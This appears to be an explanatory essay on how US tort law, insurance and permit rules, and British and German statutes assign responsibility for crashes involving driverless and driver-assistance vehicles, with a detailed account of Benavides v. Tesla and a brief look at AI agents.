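# Liability law and driverless vehicles, and what the record implies for AI agents

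## What do liability law, insurance and permits each do when a machine drives?

Driverless vehicles are cars and trucks that a computer system drives on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, a passenger car for hire. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix among the US cities that have them. Three bodies of law apply to driverless vehicles in these cities. Permit rules determine whether the vehicles may run at all, insurance law requires coverage as a condition of running them, and injury law sometimes requires someone to pay after a crash.

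Driverless vehicles were the first AI systems in wide use to face liability law, insurance and permits all at once. They are therefore evidence on whether law held the technology back after it was ready, and on whether similar rules could make the companies behind general-purpose AI agents pay for the harm they cause. Both questions are disputed, and using "liability" to cover permits and insurance as well quickly leads to wrong answers.

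### Who is driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and US regulators use the same scale. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance. It may steer, brake and keep a distance from the car ahead, but a human must supervise and remains the driver. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vehicle at Level 3 or above has an automated driving system that performs the complete "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that this task covers the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic and excludes strategic decisions such as where to go.

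At Level 3, a human must take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody has to take over, but the system works only within set limits. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to work. One feature might handle only freeway traffic jams, another only a certain neighborhood in good weather. Level 5 would have no such limits, but nobody sells a Level 5 system. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE standard, describes a developer's statement of a level and a domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do.

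SAE counts Level 3 as automated driving, but *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) groups it with "semi-autonomous" vehicles, because a human on standby can still be careless and a court can still consider whether they were. A robotaxi has no such human in the car.

### Who is in charge of an AI agent

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using software tools, with little human direction. It might write and run code, or negotiate a purchase. Weil and colleagues treat the difference between an agent and a mere tool as one of degree, which seems right. There is no equivalent of the SAE scale for classifying borderline cases.

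More parties are involved with an AI agent than with a driverless taxi. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer puts it to use, often inside its own product, and the user gives it a task. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on another firm's model and a customer asks it for a flight to Lisbon, any of the three might have prevented a costly mistake. One company can also fill two of the roles, as when a developer sells its own agent directly to the public.

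### Before, during and after

Under a permit system, a state agency decides before deployment whether a company may put vehicles on the road. It may also decide where they can drive and whether a backup driver must sit in them. The agency has to rely on evidence from before the vehicles have carried many passengers, and if it refuses a permit, the vehicles stay off the road even if they would have driven well.

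Insurance works as a condition of operating a vehicle. US states require drivers to carry a minimum of coverage for injuries to other people, and they can impose a similar duty on a company with no drivers. Lawyers call this a financial responsibility requirement, since a bond or the company's own funds can sometimes replace a policy. Its most obvious purpose is to ensure that victims get paid, but it can also affect how much care people take. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, concluded that compulsory coverage improves care where insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly, and weakens it where they cannot.

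Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongly caused the harm. It applies after the harm occurs, so a company needs no court's permission to start operating. Before then, tort law affects the company only through its managers' expectations. Managers who foresee a large judgment may spend more on safety, raise prices or stay out of a city. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore discourage deployment, but it does not forbid it as the lack of a permit does.

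A permit office must decide which precautions are worth their cost, and it may know less about that than the company does. Shavell points out that a court only needs to measure the harm if it holds injurers liable regardless of fault. This system also costs little to run while nobody gets hurt. But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent to a defendant that could never pay them, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

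### The vocabulary of injury law

Most claims after ordinary car crashes rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A driver who texts and runs into the car ahead is negligent. A sober, attentive driver who hits a cyclist at a sensible speed may owe nothing, because reasonable care does not prevent every accident. When an acchappens despite reasonable care, the victims or their own insurers bear the loss.

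Product liability shifts attention from conduct to the thing sold. It makes a maker or commercial seller liable for harm that a defective product causes, and US law recognizes three sorts of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Hot Air's *Who's at fault when a driverless car has an accident?* (2014) gives the example of a company that accidentally ships some cars with an early, flawed version of its software.
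- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Braking software that applies too little force on a downhill slope could qualify.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings. A seller might not tell buyers that its lane-keeping feature loses the road markings in snow.

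Calling product liability strict, as people often do, is misleading for driving software. Only manufacturing defects come close to liability without fault, and Weil and colleagues observe that this category fits software badly because one copy seldom differs from the next. For design defects, most states weigh the risks of the chosen design against the cost and performance of the alternative, which is close to asking whether the design was reasonable. The injured person still benefits, because they have to show only that the product was defective, not who at the company was careless.

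Under true strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A robotaxi company would pay for the injuries of a pedestrian its car struck even if no sensible precaution could have prevented the crash. American courts reserve this rule mainly for activities such as blasting. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that courts require an activity to be both highly dangerous, even when people do it carefully, and uncommon. Driving is too common to qualify. The article argues that the second condition, which is peculiar to the United States, is a mistake because it exempts dangerous activities exactly when many people engage in them. Driverless operation might still count as uncommon, but a company whose cars crash less often than human drivers do would have a good argument that it is not highly dangerous.

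Three further rules decide who pays, and how much. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, so a delivery firm pays for the harm when its employee runs a red light on the job. Comparative fault divides the loss by share of blame, so a pedestrian who is 40 percent to blame for crossing carelessly in the dark recovers 60 percent of the loss from a speeding driver. Punitive damages are added to compensation when the conduct was especially bad, for example when a manufacturer hides a braking fault.

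Economic reasoning justifies punitive damages in fewer cases than outrage would. If an injurer pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, damages of four times the harm make its expected payment equal to the harm. Shavell would therefore impose punitive damages on injurers who conceal what they do, but not on those whose accidents everyone can see.

### Washington, the states and the cities

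In the United States, the federal and state governments divide these powers. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can require recalls. States license drivers, write traffic law and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, kept that division, which depends on the driver being separate from the vehicle. An automated driving system is vehicle equipment that does the driver's job, so both governments have some claim to regulate it.

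So far the federal standards have covered equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors and airbags, and none of them tests how well software drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Federal law has affected the design of the vehicles more than their driving, because many standards assume a steering wheel and pedals. A manufacturer that wants to omit them can seek an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, NHTSA had granted one such exemption by June 2026 and was reviewing another company's petition, while most Level 4 fleets met the standards by keeping the controls.

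States largely decide who may operate automated vehicles and on what terms. By June 2026, 43 states had passed laws on these vehicles. The laws differ on permits, backup drivers and whether a company may carry paying customers or only test.

Federal law can displace state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. The original federal vehicle safety statute barred states and local governments from setting a safety standard different from the federal one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Under a separate provision of the U.S. Code, a company that meets a federal standard can still be liable in tort under common law, which judges make case by case. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a claim over a missing airbag because the federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Bills to limit state regulation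 of automated vehicles have come before Congress repeatedly since 2017, when the House passed one, but none had become law by July 2026.

Cities have the least legal authority. They manage curbs, parking and street closures to the extent their state allows, but they cannot write their own vehicle safety standards.

### Why the size of the bill matters

Economists say a firm internalizes a harm when it bears the cost and so counts it when deciding what to do. Suppose a robotaxi operator can fit its fleet with a better sensor for $2 million. The sensor would prevent five crashes that would each do $500,000 of damage, $2.5 million in all, so it is worth buying. An operator that expects to pay for all the damage will buy it, but one that expects to pay for a third would save only about $833,000 and will not. Buying the sensor saves the operator money only if it expects to pay for more than 80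 percent of the damage.

Shavell expresses the general case as a sum, x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident does. The best level of care minimizes this sum. A firm that pays h after every accident has this sum as its expected cost, so it chooses the best x. If it pays less than h, it spends too little on care. A firm may pay less because victims do not sue or cannot prove their case, because a statute caps damages, or because the firm runs out of money. A firm that has to pay more than h spends too much on care. For example, an operator liable for double the harm would spend $4 million on the same sensor to prevent $2.5 million of damage.

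Shavell suspects that liability has little effect on how people drive. About half of American tort litigation concerned car accidents when his survey appeared in 2005, yet people drive carefully mainly because they fear getting hurt or facing criminal charges. A company can't be physically injured, though it can lose its reputation and permits, so damages probably influence a fleet operator more than they ever influenced a motorist.

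### How carefully, and how much

In the simple version of this model, negligence and strict liability produce the same care but allow different amounts of the activity, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing, so he has no reason to consider the accidents that careful driving still causes when deciding how much to drive. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the standard example of people who avoid speeding but make trips whose expected harm to others exceeds the benefit to themselves.

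The same thing happens with a fleet. Suppose the operator buys the sensor and fifteen crashes still occur over 1.5 million rides, each causing $500,000 in harm. That is $7.5 million, or $5 a ride. Under strict liability, the operator pays for this harm and the fare rises by about $5, so some passengers walk or take the bus instead. Under negligence, the operator has taken reasonable care and pays nothing for those crashes. The fare leaves out the $5, so the fleet drives more miles than it would if the fare covered the harm. Courts could in principle ask whether a trip was worth making at all, but they would struggle to answer, and in practice they judge how a person drove.

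Strict liability, however, gives pedestrians who expect compensation less reason to limit how much they walk along dangerous roads, even if the law still penalizes their carelessness. No liability rule based only on care can get both sides' activity right, so the choice depends on whose activity matters more to control. Shavell thinks drivers' activity matters more in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so he favors strict liability for those collisions but does not extend it to crashes between drivers.

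Part of this analysis does not hold for automated driving. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that once most vehicles drive themselves, rules based on driver fault will do little to reduce accidents. He also argued that strict liability for manufacturers, which many commentators recommend, would tend to leave the risks unchanged. This result is theoretical and applies to roads where most vehicles are automated. Robotaxis still share the streets with human drivers, and American courts apply existing negligence and product liability rules to robotaxi crashes.

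## Who pays when a driverless car crashes in the United States?

Suppose a robotaxi turns right across a bicycle lane at dusk and hits a cyclist riding straight ahead with her lights on. She breaks a collarbone and misses six weeks of work, and her medical bills, lost pay and pain come to $80,000. If a human driver had made that turn, her lawyer would tell the driver's insurer that the driver failed to look, and the insurer would probably settle. Without a driver, she can still sue the companies involved, but she may have to prove something much harder than a careless turn.

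### Whom the cyclist can sue

| Defendant | Theory | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator | Negligence | Its staff failed to take reasonable care, for example by sending out a car with a dirty sensor, and this caused the crash |
| Developer of the automated driving system | Product liability | The system had a defective design or lacked a needed warning, and this caused the crash |
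| Vehicle maker | Product liability | Part of the car itself, such as the brakes, was defective when it left the maker |
| Another driver | Negligence | That driver carelessly caused the crash or contributed to it |

One company often fills two of these rows. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, develops its own driving system and runs fleets of cars that other companies build. The cyclist therefore doesn't have to argue over whether the operator or the developer was to blame. But Waymo may have a defense against a product liability claim, because product liability falls on makers and commercial sellers, and Waymo sells rides rather than cars. Courts have applied product liability to companies that lease or rent out goods, so the defense may well fail, but the cyclist would have to pay a lawyer to defeat it.

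Sometimes the other driver is the obvious defendant. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026. By Waymo's account, its car had slowed to a stop when a human driver began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then flew into the front of the Waymo. The cyclist was taken to the hospital with serious injuries. On those facts, the driver who made the U-turn should pay, even though Waymo had to report the crash to federal regulators.

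Vicarious liability simplifies many suits against transport companies but is of little use against a robotaxi. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, September 2026) reported that an arbitrator had held Uber liable for a driver's negligence and rejected its argument that it is not responsible for contractors. That award depended on a human driver's negligence. American law does not treat software as a person who can commit a wrong, so the cyclist can use vicarious liability only if a human, such as a technician or a remote assistant, made a mistake. She has one advantage over a passenger, who may have accepted contract terms that limit the right to sue.

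### Who counts as the operator

Traffic codes require a driver or operator to yield, stop at red lights and hold a license. States that allow cars to drive with no one inside therefore had to decide who has those duties. Under a 2017 Texas statute, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator while the system is on, even if the owner is not in the car, and the system counts as licensed. Florida law instead treats the system itself as the operator while it is on.

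The Texas rule treats the owner as the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. If the cyclist's crash happened in Austin, the police could hold the owner responsible for the failure to yield. Her lawyer would then want to use that violation as proof of negligence, as lawyers routinely do against human drivers. The owner would reply that "solely" keeps its status as operator out of the injury suit. Florida's rule also covers only traffic law, and it would be an odd basis for a damages claim anyway, because it treats the software as the operator and software has no money to pay damages. Britain and Germany have gone further and assigned financial responsibility by statute.

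### Two tests for a defective design

Her main claim against the developer would be that it designed the system badly. Courts use two tests for this, and states differ on which they prefer. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, explains that Florida uses both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use or a reasonably foreseeable one. This test suits the cyclist because most people expect that a car on a public street will not turn into a cyclist in plain view, and a jury could watch the car's own video and decide. The developer would answer that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how software should predict a bicycle's path. California's Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Soule v. General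 Motors* (1994), reserving the test for cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should be. The cyclist might therefore win under this test if she was visible for five seconds, but be unable to use it if she came out from behind a van.

Under the risk-utility test, she must offer a reasonable alternative design. Suppose she proposes that the system should brake at a lower estimated probability that a cyclist is approaching. Across the fleet, this change would prevent ten injuries like hers each year, saving $800,000. It would also make cars brake for shadows, causing thirty extra rear-end collisions at $15,000 each, or $450,000. The savings would exceed the cost, which supports her claim. With sixty extra collisions, the cost would be $900,000, and the existing design would look reasonable even though it injured her. The developer holds nearly all the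 data needed to tell which collision estimate is right.

Software updates also complicate the question of which date the court should use to judge the design. Under Florida law, the court considers the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. A three-year-old robotaxi may be running week-old code, so the parties would have to argue about which date counts. If the developer fixes the turning behavior a month after the crash, federal evidence rules prevent the cyclist from using the fix to prove a defect. She may use it to show that a better design was feasible if the developer denies that.

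### Why an $80,000 injury may not support a lawsuit

Proving an alternative design takes engineers who can read the vehicle's logs, study how its software classified the bicycle and test a different version. Suppose they charge $150,000 through trial. American injury lawyers usually advance these costs and take a share of the winnings, often a third. Even a certain win of $80,000 would not cover the engineers' fees, so a sensible lawyer would turn the case down. The same fees would be 5 percent of a $3 million claim for a spinal injury.

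The developer also has to pay lawyers and experts, so it might offer her a settlement, but it will offer less if her threat to sue is less credible. If developers mostly pay for catastrophic injuries, they have too little reason to prevent the much more common minor ones, and it would be hard to tell from court records that they aren't paying for those.

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the main American case on these questions, shows how much work a design claim can take. The family of a woman killed by a Tesla sued in April 2021 and got a verdict in August 2025. Before trial, Tesla tried to exclude three of the plaintiffs' experts, and the plaintiffs tried to exclude one of Tesla's. The judge's order on these motions and on which claims could proceed was 98 pages long. Families suing over a death could attract lawyers willing to finance that much work, but the cyclist could not.

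### What the main reform proposals would do for her

Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that because the same system drives every car in a fleet, a court can judge the system by its performance across the fleet, almost as if it were one driver. The manufacturer would not owe damages merely because a fully functioning car crashed, if testing before deployment had shown that the system was reasonably safe and the manufacturer had warned of the remaining crash risk. It would remain strictly liable for malfunctions, including hardware failures and programming errors. Geistfeld wanted federal regulators to set the testing requirements, which would make the manufacturer's obligations more predictable.

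Whether the cyclist could recover damages would depend on why the car turned. She would recover if a coding error made the system lose track of her. If the system worked as designed but predicted her speed incorrectly, she might get nothing from the manufacturer, even if she had good lights. Telling these two cases apart could require the same experts she cannot afford. The approach makes more sense as a way to encourage safe fleets than as a way to compensate people for injuries such as a broken collarbone.

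*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes replacing these lawsuits with a compensation scheme similar to workers' compensation. Manufacturers would pay for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, without proof of defect or negligence. The cyclist would need to show only her injury and its connection to the robotaxi, so the expert problem would largely disappear. In return, she would give up her tort claim and accept limits on payment for pain and suffering.

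She would be better off under this scheme, but she would have to wait for it. Abraham and Rabin would start it only when highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, and robotaxis are nowhere near that share. The scheme would also need a rule for cases like the one in Miami Beach, where it is debatable whether the injury arose from the operation of a stationary Waymo.

Shavell's 2020 proposal would make owners of automated vehicles strictly liable, but they would pay damages to the state instead of the victim. If two automated cars collide and each sustains $10,000 of damage, the accident costs $20,000. If the owners compensate each other, each bears only $10,000, although either could have avoided the accident by staying home. If each owner instead pays $10,000 to the state and repairs their own car, each bears the full $20,000 and has the right incentive to limit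 driving and choose a safe vehicle.

In the cyclist's crash, the rule would make the robotaxi's owner pay $80,000 to the state, and the cyclist would claim on her own health and disability insurance. If she had none, she would bear the loss. Shavell assumed that insurance would compensate victims, but American cyclists in 2026 can't count on that.

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) proposed the smallest change, which is to hold the computer driver to the duty of care that a human driver owes and make the manufacturer liable for a breach. The jury in the cyclist's case would then decide whether a reasonable human driver would have seen her and yielded. Jurors routinely decide that question in ordinary car cases, and the video might be enough evidence. She would not have to propose different software. Widen and Koopman argue that the cost and complexity of product claims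 make such an option necessary, and the arithmetic above supports them.

A motorist with thirty years of safe driving is still liable for one careless turn, and it isn't obvious why a developer should owe less because its system crashes less often than people do. A more serious objection to the human standard is that it may be too low for a machine. If the car's sensors could have detected the cyclist in darkness where a careful person would not have seen her, the developer would escape a negligence claim for failing to use them, and the cyclist would again have to argue that the car's design was defective.

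This proposal would help her the most and disrupt existing law the least. A court might adopt it without a statute. In *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), a motorcyclist who had collided with a self-driving test car alleged that the car itself had driven negligently. GM settled before a court decided whether that claim could succeed.

### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Benavides case concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system rather than an automated driving system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence before trial.

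On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit, two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour off highways, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and sped up to 62 while the car continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alert about them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert. The Model S went through a T-intersection and hit the Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

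McGee's statements helped Tesla. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, and that he knew it was his job to respond to stop signs. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership, he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he was able to use it on Card Sound Road.

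The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have included geofencing to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check whether McGee was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. But she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, ruling that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" in how Tesla developed and sold the product.

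### How the jury reached $243 million

McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to him and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides' parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo.

Tesla owed only its 33 percent share, or $42.57 million. Insurance Journal gives the split as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

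With the punitive award, Tesla would pay almost twice the total harm that the jury attributed to the crash, although the jury blamed McGee for most of it. By Shavell's reasoning about punitive damages, that is excessive unless Tesla usually escapes paying for similar harms. A fatal crash is hard to hide, which favors Tesla. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. If a manufacturer can withhold such data, some of its victims will never be able to prove their cases.

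In August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom for judgment in its favor, a new trial or lower damages (Tesla, 2025). It argued that the plaintiffs had inflamed the jury with evidence about data handling, other accidents and Elon Musk's predictions. Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states and several business groups support Tesla in the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

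On design, Tesla's side argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the missing features were not customary in the industry. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and get hit from behind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that the plaintiffs would require these features only in cars that already have driver assistance, so a manufacturer could reduce its liability by leaving out driver assistance, even if it saves lives overall.

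The state-of-the-art argument is strongest for automatic braking. Tesla told the trial judge that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars had found none that could avoid a crash at McGee's speed, and one of the plaintiffs' experts had not concluded that emergency braking should have activated. The argument is weaker for geofencing. Tesla's manual already identified the roads where drivers should use the steering feature, and the car already applied a different speed limit away from highways. Blocking the feature on other roads therefore seems to have been within the state of the art.

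The parties also disagree about what caused the crash. Tesla says McGee alone caused it by looking at the floor and pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Their theory was that Autopilot made him complacent and confused him about what the car could do. The 23 strikeouts help the plaintiffs because they gave Tesla notice that McGee kept relying on the system while inattentive. They also help Tesla, since they show that he ignored repeated warnings. The jury's 67–33 split is a plausible response to that evidence.

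Tesla's supporters say the company had no duty to warn that running a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous, because everyone knows it. The plaintiffs could cite a Tesla commercial that described the driver as present only for legal reasons, but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it, and he denied that Musk's statements affected his purchase. His belief that the car would stop for a parked vehicle is better evidence that the warnings failed.

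The punitive award looks the most vulnerable. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the recklessness required to that of manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, argues that a manufacturer that met industry standards and worked to reduce misuse cannot have been that reckless, especially when someone else bore most of the blame. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the features were state of the art and Tesla had warned against misuse. Bloom nevertheless found enough evidence in Benavides to leave punitive damages to the jury.

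Even if the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million as the base, which gives a ceiling of $387 million and leaves the award intact. Tesla would use its own $42.57 million share, for a ceiling of $127.71 million. It also argues that the Constitution's due process guarantee allows punitive damages no larger than that share. Ignoring interest and costs, the possible outcomes are far apart:

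| Result on appeal | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Verdict upheld in full | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial.

Tesla has kept other cases away from juries by settling them. In September, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* that Tesla had confidentially settled a suit over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire truck in California in 2023. In June, it had settled a suit over a pedestrian's death that involved its more advanced Full Self-Driving feature. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

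### What would change with nobody at the wheel

A robotaxi company could not repeat much of Tesla's defense, because it would have no driver like McGee, who pressed the accelerator, ignored warnings and was assigned 67 percent of the blame. Unless another motorist or the cyclist contributed to the crash, the companies behind the vehicle would face the whole compensatory claim. They could still argue that the technology was state of the art and that a different design would have caused other crashes. The cyclist could not argue that marketing had made a driver feel safe looking away, and she would still have to prove a defect unless the court accepted a negligence theory.

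No American jury is known to have returned a verdict against the operator of a truly driverless car for injuring someone. The best-known injury claim of this kind arose in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her, so no jury had to decide how much of the harm the human driver had caused and how much the robotaxi had caused.

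## How have Britain and Germany assigned responsibility by statute?

Britain and Germany have decided by statute much of what the Cruise settlement left open in the United States. In both countries, a person hurt by a driverless car can claim from a motor insurer without proving that the software was defective. Britain wrote a new rule for automated vehicles, while Germany mostly extended a rule it has applied to ordinary cars since 1909.

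### Britain's insurer pays first

In England, as in most of the United States, an ordinary crash claim depends on showing that a driver was negligent, which is not possible if there is no driver. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Goudkamp, a tort scholar, calls the Act by far the most significant British development on civil liability for these vehicles. The Act does not extend to Northern Ireland.

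An insurer cannot exclude this liability, except towards policyholders who make forbidden changes to the software or skip an update that they should know is critical to safety. The exception doesn't reduce what the insurer owes other people, such as an injured cyclist. Under the Act, an owner who gets hurt while the car drives itself can usually claim too, whereas an ordinary motor policy doesn't compensate a careless driver for his own injuries.

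Once it has paid the victim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim. *Clearing the road ahead*, a briefing by the law firm DWF, lists product liability claims against manufacturers among these recoveries. The insurer may therefore still have to prove a defect, but it has money and engineers, and the victim has already been paid.

The Act covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, but it does not define "caused". If a robotaxi brakes properly for a child and a van hits the robotaxi from behind, a court would have to decide whether the robotaxi caused the van driver's injuries.

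A more basic limit is that the rule applies only to vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The rule took effect in April 2021, but in May 2026 the government still stated on its page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* that the minister "will publish" a list. The rule therefore seems to have applied to no vehicles in its first five years.

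### Who answers for the driving

Besides compensation, drivers have other responsibilities, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* transfers most of these to companies, including answering for traffic offenses.

The transport secretary may authorize a vehicle that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road, and must specify where and in what circumstances it can do so. Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety in Britain overall. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The standard is used only to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself and plays no part in a victim's claim for compensation, unlike the human standard that Widen and Koopman propose.

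Every authorized vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company of good repute and financial standing that is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. This would probably be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system. If the vehicle does something that would be a traffic offense if a human driver did it, the minister can fine the company, suspend the authorization, or order the company to prevent a repeat. The minister can also order it to compensate road users for loss, inconvenience or annoyance.

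A vehicle that travels with nobody ready to take over would also need a licensed operator, which has to detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as a stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance. A company like Waymo could fill both roles.

Other cars will drive themselves for only part of a trip. The person who could take control is the *user-in-charge*, who commits no offense if the car speeds or drives dangerously while the system is driving. According to PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by a road safety group, the user-in-charge remains responsible for the car's roadworthiness and for taking over when the system signals. The car has to give enough warning and must handle the situation safely if the person doesn't respond. Someone who ignores the warning still loses the immunity when the time to take over runs out. George McGee, the driver in the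 Benavides case, would never have had this immunity, because Autopilot required him to supervise throughout.

The strictest provisions make it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold information it has a duty to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A company that took all reasonable precautions has a defense. Senior managers who consent to the offense are also guilty. The British offenses could apply before anyone is hurt, whereas in Benavides a judge sanctioned Tesla over crash data years after the crash. But they protect victims only indirectly, because the company owes the information to the government, which may share it only as regulations allow.

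### What is in force

Most of the 2024 Act was not yet in force in December 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* give the dates for the parts that have taken effect or are scheduled to.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since April 21, 2021 |
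| Tampering offense covers self-driving software | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since May 15, 2026, with minor exceptions |
| Ban on marketing driver assistance as "self-driving" | Starts January 7, 2027 |
| Authorization, self-driving entities, operator licensing, safety-information offenses, user-in-charge immunity | Not in force; due in late 2027 |

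The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and a consultation on the draft closed only in September.

In the meantime, a company can run vehicles with no safety driver under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The company must obtain an exemption from certain vehicle regulations, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended, get the vehicle listed under the 2018 Act, and buy insurance that covers the insurer's liability under that Act. The insurer-pays-first rule would therefore cover the first pilot vehicle. Carrying passengers requires a further permit, which in London needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Digital Policy Alert reports that the first permits last about 12 to 18 months.

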